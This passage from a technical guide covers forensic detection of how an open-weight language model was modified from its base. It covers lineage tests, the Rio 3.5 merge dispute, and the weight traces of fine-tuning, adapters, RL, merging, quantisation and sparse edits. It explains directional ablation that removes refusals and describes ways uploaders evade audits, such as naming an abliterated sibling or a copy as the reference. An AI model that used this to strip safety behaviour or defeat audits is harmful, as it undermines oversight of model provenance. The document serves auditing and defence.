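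- the geometric relations between the token vectors
- the distribution of those vectors' lengths
- the values in the small normalisation layers
- the way the size of the weights varies with depth
- the cosine between sampled weights from corresponding layers

The kit combines them into a score from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.70, it correctly classified 96.4% of 111 pairs (55 related and 56 unrelated). Cisco chose the pairs and reported the figures itself. The published precision and recall imply that the four errors were three missed relatives and one false alarm. Each involved drastic restructuring, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers. Zhu and colleagues would call such a pair independent if the small model started from new random weights, so part of the error rate depends on how "related" is defined.

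The kit's first stage calls for more caution. According to Help Net Security, it compares configurations before loading any weights and classifies models with identical architecture specifications as related. Taken literally, this rule would classify the two OLMo models that Zhu and colleagues trained from different starting weights as related. The kit correctly separated OpenLLaMA from Llama 2, so the real rule may be stricter than described, but an examiner should still require evidence from the weight signals. The kit can also search for candidate bases by comparing a checkpoint with fingerprints of about 150 base models.

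Other methods use traces of a model's random starting weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that biases from initialisation persist through extensive training and can distinguish models that differ only in their starting weights.

Some starting weights even survive training unchanged. On 12 November 2026, UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, published an analysis of six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. As Kasanmascheff explains in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, weights for tokens that never occur in training can keep their original random values, and the arrangement of those values depends on how many processing units the chip has. An Nvidia B300, a Blackwell chip, reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit, while an older H100 did not reproduce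 them. The method also matched the disclosed hardware of 24 other models, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. The group cautions that its findings don't show where the chips were, how the companies got access or whether anyone violated export controls, as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. It considers it likely but unproven that the same chips created the starting weights and did the training. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. If the finding holds up, identical surviving rows in two checkpoints would be strong evidence that they share an origin, but wouldn't show which is the parent.

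### Choosing among relatives

An examiner who has found the right model family can subtract each plausible member's weights from the modified model's weights in turn. The true parent usually gives the smallest difference, because the difference from any other candidate also includes the change between that candidate and the parent. This can fail if the two changes partly cancel.

Unchanged tensors are better evidence. Most of the Gemma edits left most tensors identical to the base, whereas post-training changed nearly every entry in Qwen3-8B. If several large matrices in the unlabelled checkpoint exactly match Base A's instruct version but not its pretrained version, the checkpoint almost certainly came from the instruct version or from another model that shares those matrices. Matches in small tensors are weaker evidence, since post-training may leave them unchanged. Full fine-tuning can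 change every tensor, so there may be no exact matches.

### Honest mistakes and false declarations

Hurtado tested what happens when someone uses the wrong reference by accident, comparing an abliterated Qwen3 model with the pretrained version instead of the instruct version it came from. The rank-one energy fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the detector still caught the edit.

This was a single case, and probably a favourable one. If the two changes were unrelated and the post-training change was spread over many directions, a rank-one energy of 0.77 implies that the edit was nearly twice as large as the post-training change in the matrices Hurtado measured. For a 2% edit on top of an 8.4% post-training change, the same calculation gives about 0.05, so an examiner would probably miss the edit.

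Deliberately declaring the wrong parent is more dangerous than doing so by mistake. Without any training, an uploader can name an already abliterated sibling as the parent, so that the subtraction cancels most of the edit the two models share. Hurtado tried this with two checkpoints, and both escaped detection. Again without training, an uploader can present a copy of the checkpoint as its own reference, which makes the weight difference exactly zero.

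Hurtado concludes that an auditor should reject references chosen by the uploader and ask for a hash signed by the publisher or a hardware-backed record of the training. A hash is a short string computed from a file's bytes, and changing even one weight changes it. The signature shows that the publisher vouches for the hash. If the examiner's copy of Base A has the signed hash, it is the file the publisher released and not an abliterated variant.

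But the signature doesn't show that the unlabelled checkpoint was made from Base A, or that the publisher described Base A truthfully, since anyone can sign an abliterated model and call it a base. Hurtado suggests running the refusal check on the reference as well, but hasn't tested this. A hash can also fail to match for harmless reasons, because saving the same weights with different tensor names or in a different number format changes the bytes. A hardware-backed training record could document which base a variant was made from, but only if the variant's developer had made one.

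### The Rio 3.5 dispute

In 2026, IplanRIO, the city of Rio de Janeiro's technology company, released Rio 3.5. The original model card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, described it as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B". On 14 June, Nex-AGI, the developer of another Qwen variant called Nex-N2-Pro, disputed this. Its *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026) claims that Rio's weights were about 0.6 times Nex-N2-Pro's plus 0.4 times Qwen's, with no sign of any training by IplanRIO.

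Nex-AGI's first argument was based on the model's behaviour. It removed a built-in instruction that began "You are Rio" and asked the model 120 questions about its identity. The model called itself Nex in 95 answers and Rio in none. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) points out that a model can also pick up another model's name from its training data, so these answers alone don't prove Nex-AGI's claim.

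The weight analysis is much stronger evidence. If Rio is a mixture with a share α of Nex, then for every tensor

W_Rio − W_Qwen = α × (W_Nex − W_Qwen)

Nex-AGI estimated α for each type of component and measured how closely the two differences lined up. AkitaOnRails gives the results:

| Component | Estimated α | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward experts | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Output matrix | 0.574 | 0.991 |
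| Attention | about 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear-attention projections | about 0.586 | 0.984 |

Two unrelated changes to matrices of this size would have a cosine close to zero. Nex-AGI also says that other fine-tuned models don't fit such a mixture.

Squaring the cosines shows that the mixture accounts for 97–99% of the squared difference between Rio and Qwen. The remainder could come from a little extra training, but rounding is a simpler explanation. Saving a merged model in BF16 adds an error of about 0.15% of the weights' size, which would be enough to explain the remainder if Rio differed from Qwen by about 1%. Rounding doesn't so easily explain why α varies between components and stays below 0.6. IplanRIO may have used different proportions for different components.

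IplanRIO then replaced the model card. The new one, prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, confirms that the model was built by merging Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen. It says the team also trained the merged model with the help of a stronger one, but mistakenly uploaded the version from before that training. IplanRIO apologises and promises the correct file.

Both sides therefore agree that the published checkpoint was a merge. The exact proportions come from Nex-AGI's analysis, which no one had independently reproduced when AkitaOnRails wrote about it on 15 June. The correct file hadn't appeared by then either, so outsiders couldn't check the claim of further training. Once they have it, they can subtract the best-fitting mixture of Nex and Qwen and see whether the remainder is larger than rounding error.

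An examiner who trusted the original card would have used Qwen as the reference, and a lineage test would have correctly shown a shared origin. The weight difference would have looked like ordinary post-training, because it was Nex-AGI's post-training of Qwen, scaled down to about 57%. An examiner who chose the reference with the smallest weight difference would have picked Nex, which is closer to Rio than Qwen is. Subtracting Nex's weights would then have suggested that someone had undone about 43% of Nex-AGI's training. Detecting the merge requires a comparison with both models, so even if the unlabelled checkpoint closely matches Base A, the examiner should also compare its weight difference from Base A with those of Base A's best-known variants.

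## What each kind of modification leaves in the weights and outputs

With the right reference, the weight difference contains only the changes made between Base A and the unlabelled checkpoint. Its form depends on the method's arithmetic. For example, adding the product of two thin matrices can't produce a high-rank difference, and rounding every weight to a coarse grid can't leave most weights unchanged. We can predict most of this form from the arithmetic for adapters, merges, quantisation and direct edits, but much less of it for reinforcement learning, where researchers disagree about what causes the pattern they measured.

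### Full fine-tuning

Suppose a weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector y = Wx. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is g xᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to y. Entry (i, j) of this matrix is g_i × x_j, so every row is a multiple of x and the matrix has rank one. A training step with learning rate η adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a batch:

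ΔW after one step = −η × Σ_t g_t x_tᵀ

The rank of a single step's update can be as high as the number of tokens in the batch. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa-base, a small model whose hidden vectors have 768 entries, on batches of 16 texts with up to 512 tokens each. One batch can hold 8,192 tokens, so a single step can reach full rank. Most developers also use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate or less at each step, whatever its size.

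We should therefore expect full fine-tuning to change nearly every weight, by similar absolute amounts, along many directions at once. A few directions should be stronger than the rest because the tokens in a dataset share patterns. Measurements are consistent with this. After full fine-tuning on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the updates to RoBERTa had an entropy effective rank above 400 out of 768. In three pairs of published models, *The Path Not Taken* found that supervised fine-tuning left 0.6%, 2.8% and 18.8% of the weights unchanged.

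Narrow fine-tuning, by contrast, can put most of the change along a few directions. If all the training texts are alike, the vectors g and x are similar for every token, so the rank-one terms line up. This may be why Hurtado found that rank-one energy stayed high in six full fine-tunes of Qwen models, whereas Altaf's fine-tune on 10,000 varied instructions had a rank-one energy of only 4.2%. An examiner who finds a concentrated difference therefore can't rule out ordinary training.

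The outputs depend on what the developer trained the model to do, so they have no fixed pattern. Further pretraining on new text updates the weights in the same way as supervised fine-tuning and leaves the same kind of weight difference, so you can't tell the two apart from the weights alone.

### Low-rank adapters

Every column of the product BA is a linear combination of the columns of B, so if B has r columns, the rank of BA can't exceed r. For example, if B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 4), the product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). The second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1. When an adapter with r = 16 modifies a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the difference from the base matrix has at most 16 non-zero singular values, regardless of the training data or how long the developer trains the adapter.

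Rounding the merged weights to BF16 can hide this pattern, as it did for the two Gemma adapters, but only when the adapter is very weak. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the adapter changes them by 1% of their size, spread evenly over 16 directions. Each of the 16 singular values is then about 0.2, while the largest from rounding errors is about 0.004.

The number of strong directions does not reliably indicate r. Developers multiply BA by a scaling factor, and when Shuttleworth and colleagues set this factor to about 0.01, even an adapter with r = 768, which is high enough not to limit the update's rank in RoBERTa, produced updates with an effective rank below 100. Several adapters merged one after another can have a higher combined rank than any one of them. Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn and merged an adapter after each. If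 each of six adapters has r = 8, together they can leave up to 48 directions.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also describe a trace in the modified matrix itself. They compare each of the ten strongest singular directions of the fine-tuned matrix with every singular direction of the original. If the highest cosine is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, they call the direction an "intruder dimension". A vector can have a low cosine with every original direction even though those directions span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, a vector at equal angles to all of them has a cosine of 1/64 with each.

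Models trained with adapters had many intruder dimensions, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. In LLaMA2-7B, intruders appeared in adapters with r up to 256. In RoBERTa, they appeared consistently up to r = 16. Even so, the adapted and fully fine-tuned RoBERTa models were about equally accurate (on MNLI, for example, 86.8% with r = 1 and 87.5% with full fine-tuning). Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to existing directions.

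One exception is an adapter with r = 2,048, trained on mathematics, which left no intruders and looked like full fine-tuning. Another appeared in models trained on code. When the researchers looked beyond the top ten directions, adapters and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruders, probably because code is so far from the original training text. Any sufficiently strong rank-one addition, even a random one, should also create an intruder, because a random vector is nearly at right angles to all the existing directions. An intruder therefore suggests a strong low-rank change but doesn't show that anyone trained an adapter.

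Shuttleworth and colleagues find that full fine-tuning preserves the original directions, whereas *The Path Not Taken* reports that supervised fine-tuning rotates them substantially. The first study compares fine-tuning with adapters and the second compares it with reinforcement learning, and they also use different models and measures. The two results are compatible if supervised fine-tuning rotates the main directions less than a typical adapter does and more than reinforcement learning does.

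Intruder dimensions also affect the outputs. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics with r = 256, the researchers shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This lowered the mathematics score by only 0.1% and removed a third of the damage to the model's predictions on general text. The number of intruders and this damage had a rank correlation of 0.97 across RoBERTa training runs with different learning rates, and 0.59 in LLaMA2-7B.

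Adapters usually did less of this damage than full fine-tuning, but at high learning rates they did more. The size of the output change is therefore poor evidence of whether a developer used an adapter. A low-rank weight change is also weak evidence of the training objective, since an adapter can store the result of supervised or reinforcement learning equally well. *The Path Not Taken* cites a report in which rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

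### Reinforcement learning and unchanged weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, which it defines to include preference-based methods such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 training steps.

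Nearly all matrices had a similar share of unchanged weights, and the changes had 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank. A difference can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with non-zero entries all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a rank of 4,096, although only 0.02% of its entries are non-zero. An examiner can therefore distinguish this pattern from a low-rank adapter, which normally changes most entries but only along a few directions.

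The reported share of unchanged weights depends on the tolerance used to compare them. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by at most 0.00001, which is too lenient for small weights in BF16. In their appendix, they repeated the count with a tolerance a thousand times stricter. The share fell from 80.8% to 52.5% for a model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and from 96.0% to 71.8% for one trained with a preference method. It barely changed for a DeepSeek mathematics model. The appendix also includes a model missing from the main table, with 53% of weights unchanged under the lenient tolerance and 50% under the strict one.

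*The Path Not Taken* counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored BF16 value was identical before and after training. In twelve models trained with reinforcement learning, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged. The most useful comparison is between two variants of Qwen3-14B-Base that perform similarly on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning left 18.8% of the base's weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.3% unchanged.

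Supervised training can leave the same trace, however. Mukherjee and colleagues compared models by whether the training texts resembled what the model would have written itself:

| Model and training | Texts close to the model's own | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, supervised on its own correct answers | yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same in repeated rounds | yes | 69.4% |
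| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised on other texts | no | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO after supervised training | yes | 81.4% |
| Zephyr-7B, DPO | no | 7.7% |

They conclude that how well the texts match the model matters more than the algorithm. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so it needs little adjustment to reproduce them. Several of the models compared are public checkpoints whose developers may have used different learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the texts.

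The trace also disappears easily. Many developers apply supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning second. In one such model, Klear-Reasoner-8B, the first stage left 0.6% of the weights unchanged and the second left 69.5% unchanged. Someone who subtracts the pretrained model instead of the intermediate one sees the combined changes from both stages, which affect almost every weight.

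### How much of the sparsity comes from rounding

Mukherjee and colleagues describe about 70% of the weights in one model as untouched throughout training, but they worked from BF16 checkpoints, which don't record small movements. Their own training runs used a learning rate of 0.0000005. At that rate, a weight of 0.02 must move in the same direction for about 120 steps before its BF16 value changes. At 0.00001, the rate Shuttleworth and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, this takes about six steps.

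Several experiments support the rounding explanation. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed the same but the sparsity vanished. In *The Path Not Taken*, raising the learning rate also removed most of the sparsity. In *SparseRL-Sync*, the gap between BF16 and 32-bit weights appeared in all five reinforcement-learning set-ups tested.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main control on the sparsity of weight updates, because it sets how large an update can be. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) predicts from the sizes of the weights and updates that 0.3% to 0.7% of the BF16 weights in Qwen3-1.7B should change per step at a learning rate of 0.000001. The measured share was 0.4% to 0.5%.

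Rounding would also explain why the normalisation layers' weights almost never changed in the original study. These weights are often close to 1, where BF16 values are much further apart than they are near 0. At Mukherjee and colleagues' learning rate, a weight just above 1 would need about 7,800 steps in the same direction to reach the next value.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning also tends to change particular weights. *The Path Not Taken* argues that it does and that BF16 only makes this tendency visible. Its evidence comes from five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base with different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In one layer, this ratio averaged between 0.55 and 0.60 for each type of matrix, whereas changes placed at random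 would have given 0.37 to 0.47. The changed weights formed stripes along rows and columns. They also tended to avoid "principal weights", the entries that are largest in a low-rank approximation of the matrix.

The random baseline is too low because it ignores the sizes of the weights. All five models started with the same small weights, and small weights change more readily in BF16 than large ones. Suppose half the weights are small and change with probability 0.9, while the other half are large and change with probability 0.3. Two otherwise unrelated runs will have an overlap of 0.60, and the random baseline will be 0.43. These are very close to the published values, so differences in weight size could account for most of the overlap.

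The same objection applies to an experiment meant to show the cause. The researchers rotated or permuted the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's function. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the updates. But these operations also change which positions hold small weights, so rounding would produce the same result. Repeating the overlap measurement on 32-bit checkpoints, or against a baseline matched for weight size, would help distinguish the explanations.

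Reinforcement learning left the strongest singular directions of the weight matrices almost unrotated and their singular values nearly identical, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The pattern also appeared in models trained as agents and in models trained on human preferences. This could be partly because the reinforcement-learning updates were smaller, since a smaller change rotates the directions less. The comparison matched some models on their mathematics scores, but not on the size of the weight change.

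As a further argument for a special subnetwork, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models matched the originals on 94.0% of the weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method. Most of this agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights kept their starting values in both versions. If 81% of the weights were frozen for DPO and 77% for PRIME, as the published models suggest, only about two thirds of the trained weights matched for DPO and three fifths for PRIME. The restricted models scored slightly higher on average than the originals, however, so training the remaining weights brought no visible benefit.

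If a large share of the BF16 weights are exactly unchanged, and these are spread evenly across the layers, that is good evidence of training with small steps. Reinforcement learning is a common cause, but preference-based training and supervised training on the model's own answers are also plausible.

### Reinforcement learning and the distance in outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning finds solutions close to the base in KL divergence, even without a penalty for moving away. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and compares their scores. The reward depended only on whether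 the answer was correct. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their older abilities. The difference was clearest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of older abilities.

Reinforcement learning and supervised training can move a model different distances from the base even when both make it always answer correctly. Suppose the base gives a probability of 0.3 to one correct answer, 0.1 to a second correct answer and 0.6 to a wrong one. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and reinforces the correct ones. If it removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio between the other two, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and KL(variant‖base) is 0.92 nats. If supervised training uses a dataset that always gives the second answer, that answer's probability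 rises to 1 and the KL is 2.30 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first solution has the lowest possible KL among all models that are always right. They also prove that policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO, converges to such a solution under certain conditions. One condition is that any mixture of two allowed models is also allowed, which isn't generally true of neural networks. The theorem is also about minimising KL(variant‖base), whereas the experiments mostly use KL(base‖variant). This difference matters little in their small image-classification test, where the two directions explained 93% and 96% of the variation in forgetting.

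One experiment compared four training methods on the science questions to find out which part of reinforcement learning keeps the KL low. Two methods trained on the model's current answers, one using only correct answers and the other also penalising wrong ones. The other two trained on fixed texts, again with and without wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's current answers reached the same accuracy as the fixed-text methods, with a much smaller KL. Including wrong answers made little difference.

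Supervised fine-tuning can also produce a low KL if the training texts are close to what the model would write. In the image-classification test, the researchers calculated which correct labels required the smallest KL and used them to train a model with supervised learning. This model forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same result as reinforcement learning itself.

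The finding is hard to apply to an unlabelled checkpoint. It comes from comparing models that are equally good at a known new task, with KL measured on that task. An examiner rarely knows the task or has a supervised counterpart to compare with. Shenfeld and colleagues tested moderate-sized models and left open whether the pattern holds for much larger ones. The low KL doesn't seem to result from sparse weight updates, because training in 32-bit precision removed the sparsity without changing performance.

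### Merging

If someone merges two variants of one base with weights a and b, and gives the base the remaining 1 − a − b, the differences combine in the same proportions:

ΔW_merge = a × ΔW₁ + b × ΔW₂

If the two parents and the base are available, the examiner can recover a and b by least squares, which chooses the values that minimise the squared size of ΔW_merge − aΔW₁ − bΔW₂. Write ⟨X, Y⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries in two matrices. The best values satisfy two equations:

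a⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₁⟩ + b⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = ⟨ΔW₁, ΔW_merge⟩

a⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ + b⟨ΔW₂, ΔW₂⟩ = ⟨ΔW₂, ΔW_merge⟩

Suppose the parents' differences are diag(2, 0) and diag(1, 1), and the merge has diag(1.25, 0.25). The equations become 4a + 2b = 2.5 and 2a + 2b = 1.5, so a = 0.5 and b = 0.25. Comparing the merge with each parent separately would give a = 0.625 and b = 0.75, which are too high because the two parents' differences overlap. The Rio model needed only one equation because it had only one variant mixed into the base.

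A single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix gives 16.8 million equations for two unknowns, so a close fit can't be due to chance. The examiner can solve for the unknowns in each matrix separately. Similar values throughout the model suggest a uniform merge, while values that jump between 0 and 1 suggest that whole layers came from different models. If the fit is off by more than rounding error, there may be a third parent or further training, or the merge may have used a method that discards some of the changes before adding them.

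The estimates become unstable when the parents are very similar. If their differences from the base have a cosine of 0.99, errors in a and b are about seven times as large as they would be for unrelated parents. The sum a + b is still reliable, but the examiner can't say with confidence how much came from each parent.

Without the parent models, a merge is difficult to recognise. Averaging two fully fine-tuned models gives a dense weight difference from the base with many directions, as a single full fine-tune does. Merging two adapters with r = 16 gives up to 32 directions, which a single larger adapter could also produce. A low KL could result from an uploader mixing a variant with its base to weaken its changes. For small changes, the Fisher formula predicts that mixing the two half and half cuts the KL to a quarter, because KL grows with the square of the weight change.

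### Quantisation

Rounding weights to a grid with spacing s produces errors between −s/2 and s/2, with a standard deviation of about s/√12. A common quantisation scheme divides the weights into small blocks and scales the grid to cover the largest weight in each block. With 64 normally distributed weights in a block, the largest is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from zero. A 4-bit grid has 16 points across this range, which gives a relative edit size of about 10%. An 8-bit grid has 256 points and gives about 0.6%.

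Measured by weight distance, rounding to 4 bits changes a model more than post-training changed Qwen3-8B (8.4%). But the rounding errors have no common direction, so the difference has nearly the same rank-one energy as random noise. Some quantisation methods choose the rounded values together so that their errors partly cancel on sample texts. This makes the errors less random, but the weights still lie on the quantisation grid.

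The clearest trace of quantisation is the grid of values it rounds weights to, which an examiner can find without a reference model. Even after a 4-bit file is converted back to BF16, each block usually contains no more than 16 distinct values, whereas a normal block of 64 weights contains many more. Fine-tuning the converted model blurs the grid, and merging an adapter into it adds a low-rank change. Random noise can match the size and shape of the rounding errors, but it doesn't put the weights on a grid.

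8-bit quantisation shifts the log-likelihoods of related models in similar directions. Kishino and colleagues report an average cosine similarity between these shifts of 0.98 among Llama 2 models, 0.96 among nine Mistral models and 0.91 among seven Llama 3 models.

The examiner could therefore test the unlabelled checkpoint by quantising Base A, measuring the shift on the same passages and checking whether the checkpoint's shift points the same way. But a fairly high cosine is normal, since even models drawn at random from all families averaged 0.67. The examiner would also need to know how well the shifts from fine-tuning align. The study's KL values for 8-bit copies also look far too high, and whatever inflated them may have raised the cosines too. Repeating the comparison with copies whose KL is known to be small would show whether it did.

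### Directional ablation

Let r be a direction of length one in the space of a matrix's outputs. Removing everything that W writes along r gives

W′ = W − r rᵀW, so ΔW = −r (rᵀW)

Removing one direction from a weight matrix changes it by a column multiplied by a row, so the difference from the base has rank one and a rank-one energy of 100% before rounding. Removing k independent directions gives a difference of rank at most k. Unedited matrices are identical to the base.

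The formula also predicts the size of the edit. In a matrix with d output coordinates, an average direction carries 1/d of the matrix's squared size, so removing it gives a relative edit size of 1/√d. For the Gemma model, d is 3,840, so the predicted size is 1.6%. In that comparison, the three edits with a rank-one energy of 100% had average relative sizes between 1.7% and 2.2%. Changes of this size survive BF16 rounding, which would lower the rank-one energy only to about 99%.

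Other edits also commonly produce rank-one changes. A rank-one adapter makes one in every matrix it modifies, and some methods for rewriting a single fact make one in a feed-forward matrix. Two further properties help distinguish ablation. If someone removed the same direction r from several matrices, the leading output direction of ΔW is the same in all of them, up to sign. The edited matrices also satisfy rᵀW′ = 0, so they produce no output along r, which would happen with an adapter only by coincidence. Partial edits lack this second property.

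These checks can show that somebody erased a direction, but not what the direction did. Looking for intruder dimensions doesn't help, because Shuttleworth and colleagues look for them among the ten strongest directions of the edited matrix, and ablation leaves none there. The removed direction has a singular value of zero, so it ranks last.

Quantising a model after an ablation can make the edit look like noise when judged by rank-one energy alone. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, adding 4-bit rounding errors to a typical ablation lowers the rank-one energy from nearly 100% to about 2.4%. But the largest singular value is still about five times the largest that rounding errors alone would produce, so the edit is easy to see in the full list of singular values.

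The edit changes the output probabilities little on prompts where the model wrote almost nothing along the direction r, but it can change them completely where the model relied on r. The average KL on a general prompt set can therefore be small or large.

### Sparse direct edits

An edit that changes only a few weights usually has to change them by a lot to affect the model. Suppose an edit changes 100 entries by 0.1 in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. The relative edit size is 1.2%, the same as between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Instruct version, but 99.999% of the entries are unchanged. The largest entry of ΔW is about 410 times the root-mean-square entry, compared with five to six times in a matrix of normally distributed noise of the same size.

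This ratio distinguishes sparse edits, which produce large outliers in a few places, from the sparse changes that small training steps leave. After reinforcement learning, a changed BF16 weight has often moved by only one or two representable values, and the changes occur in every layer.

Edits to whole neurons have more structure, because a hidden unit corresponds to one row of the up matrix and one column of the down matrix. Doubling one column of a down matrix in Llama-3.1-8B changes 1 in 14,336 of its entries and gives a relative edit size of about 0.8%. The difference has rank one, as in directional ablation, so rank-one energy alone can't distinguish the two. However, the neuron edit's input direction has a single non-zero entry, while the directions in an ablation normally have thousands.

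Accidental damage can also look like a sparse edit. A corrupted exponent bit can turn a BF16 weight into a huge outlier. If a developer trains the vectors for a few new or unused tokens, only those rows of the embedding matrix change. The outputs may stay exactly the same on prompts that don't involve the edited weights, as with an unused token. They may change throughout if the edited neurons are active on most text.

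### The traces side by side

| Method | Weight trace | Output trace | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervised fine-tuning | Nearly every weight changed; many directions, a few of them stronger | Depends on the training texts; often larger KL than reinforcement learning at equal skill | Further pretraining; preference-based training on unfamiliar texts; a merge of fine-tuned models |
| Low-rank adapter | At most r directions per matrix; often new strong directions in the modified matrix | No reliable pattern | Several smaller adapters; narrow full fine-tuning; any strong low-rank edit |
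| Reinforcement learning | Many BF16 weights unchanged, spread over all layers; high rank; main directions barely rotated | Small KL on the new task for the skill gained | Preference-based training; supervised training on the model's own answers; any training with a very low learning rate |
| Merging | Weighted sum of the parents' differences | Predicted to be weaker than the parents' changes when the base has a large share | A single fine-tuned model or larger adapter, if the parents are unknown |
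| Quantisation | Small errors almost everywhere; few distinct values per block | Tiny KL at 8 bits, larger at 4; shifts may align within a model family | Random noise, which has no grid; light fine-tuning, by KL alone |
| Directional ablation | One direction, often the same one in several matrices; the edited matrices no longer write along it | Concentrated on prompts where the model used the direction | Adapter with r = 1; edit to a single fact; edit that strengthens refusals |
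| Sparse direct edit | Few changed entries, with large outliers | From no change on most prompts to a change on all of them | Corrupted file; training of a few token vectors; ablation, by rank-one energy alone |

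## Inferring the method from the traces

The examiner of the unlabelled checkpoint has to work backwards, from a trace to the method that left it. Suppose its weight difference from Base A has a rank-one energy close to 100% in every altered matrix. A tempting argument goes like this:

1. Directional ablation leaves a rank-one weight difference.
2. This checkpoint has a rank-one weight difference.
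3. So someone ablated a direction.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a rank-one adapter leaves a rank-one difference too. The argument needs another premise, that other methods rarely leave this trace. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on it:

odds of M given T = prior odds of M × P(T | M) / P(T | other methods)

If ablation leaves the trace 95% of the time and other methods leave it 5% of the time, finding the trace multiplies the odds of ablation by 19, the ratio of the two rates. If other methods leave it half the time, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.9. The rate for other methods is an average, weighted by how common each method is among the checkpoints the examiner might meet. Experiments on ablation alone don't measure that rate.

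### How often other methods leave the same trace

Altaf's experiments support the missing premise, since none of the runs could be mistaken for an ablation. In full fine-tunes on instructions, preferences, Wikipedia articles and code, the top direction of the weight difference held 4–10% of the energy on average. Scrambled text gave the highest share, at most 21%.

In Hurtado's six full fine-tunes of Qwen models, by contrast, rank-one energy stayed high as the models stopped refusing. Hurtado doesn't give the values, but elsewhere uses 0.5 as the cut-off for a high value. The cause may be narrow training data or something else. Either way, high rank-one energy alone can't distinguish ablation from ordinary training, so the examiner also has to check whether the edited matrices have all stopped writing along the same output direction.

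A trace can also come from the training procedure, regardless of what the model learned. Altaf trained a Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then trained a control the same way after swapping the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs. On new pairs, the properly trained model preferred the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%. Their rank-one energies were 5.8% and 5.7%. Their strongest directions overlapped by 0.27, about as much as those of two proper runs (0.28). The experiment covers only one model, and half the control's pairs were unchanged, but the results suggest that these measures depend mostly on the procedure.

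The first premise can also fail, because one label may cover several methods. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, gave 14 models pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and measured how far apart the two groups were in the models' internal activity. In an abliterated Llama model, the groups were 3.3 standard deviations apart, and the direction between them had a cosine of 0.30 with the original direction. In an abliterated Gemma model, the groups were 4.5 standard deviations apart, and the cosine was 0.84. Messenger concludes that the two edits were different procedures with the same name. Messenger also reports that comparing directions detects the Gemma edit, although the paper's stated cut-off of 0.8 would not flag a cosine of 0.84.

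The same test flagged Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official release, with a separation of 1.4. Messenger counts the flag as correct because the model complied with 19 of 20 harmful requests. The flag does match the model's behaviour, but an examiner would be wrong to infer that someone had removed the refusals.

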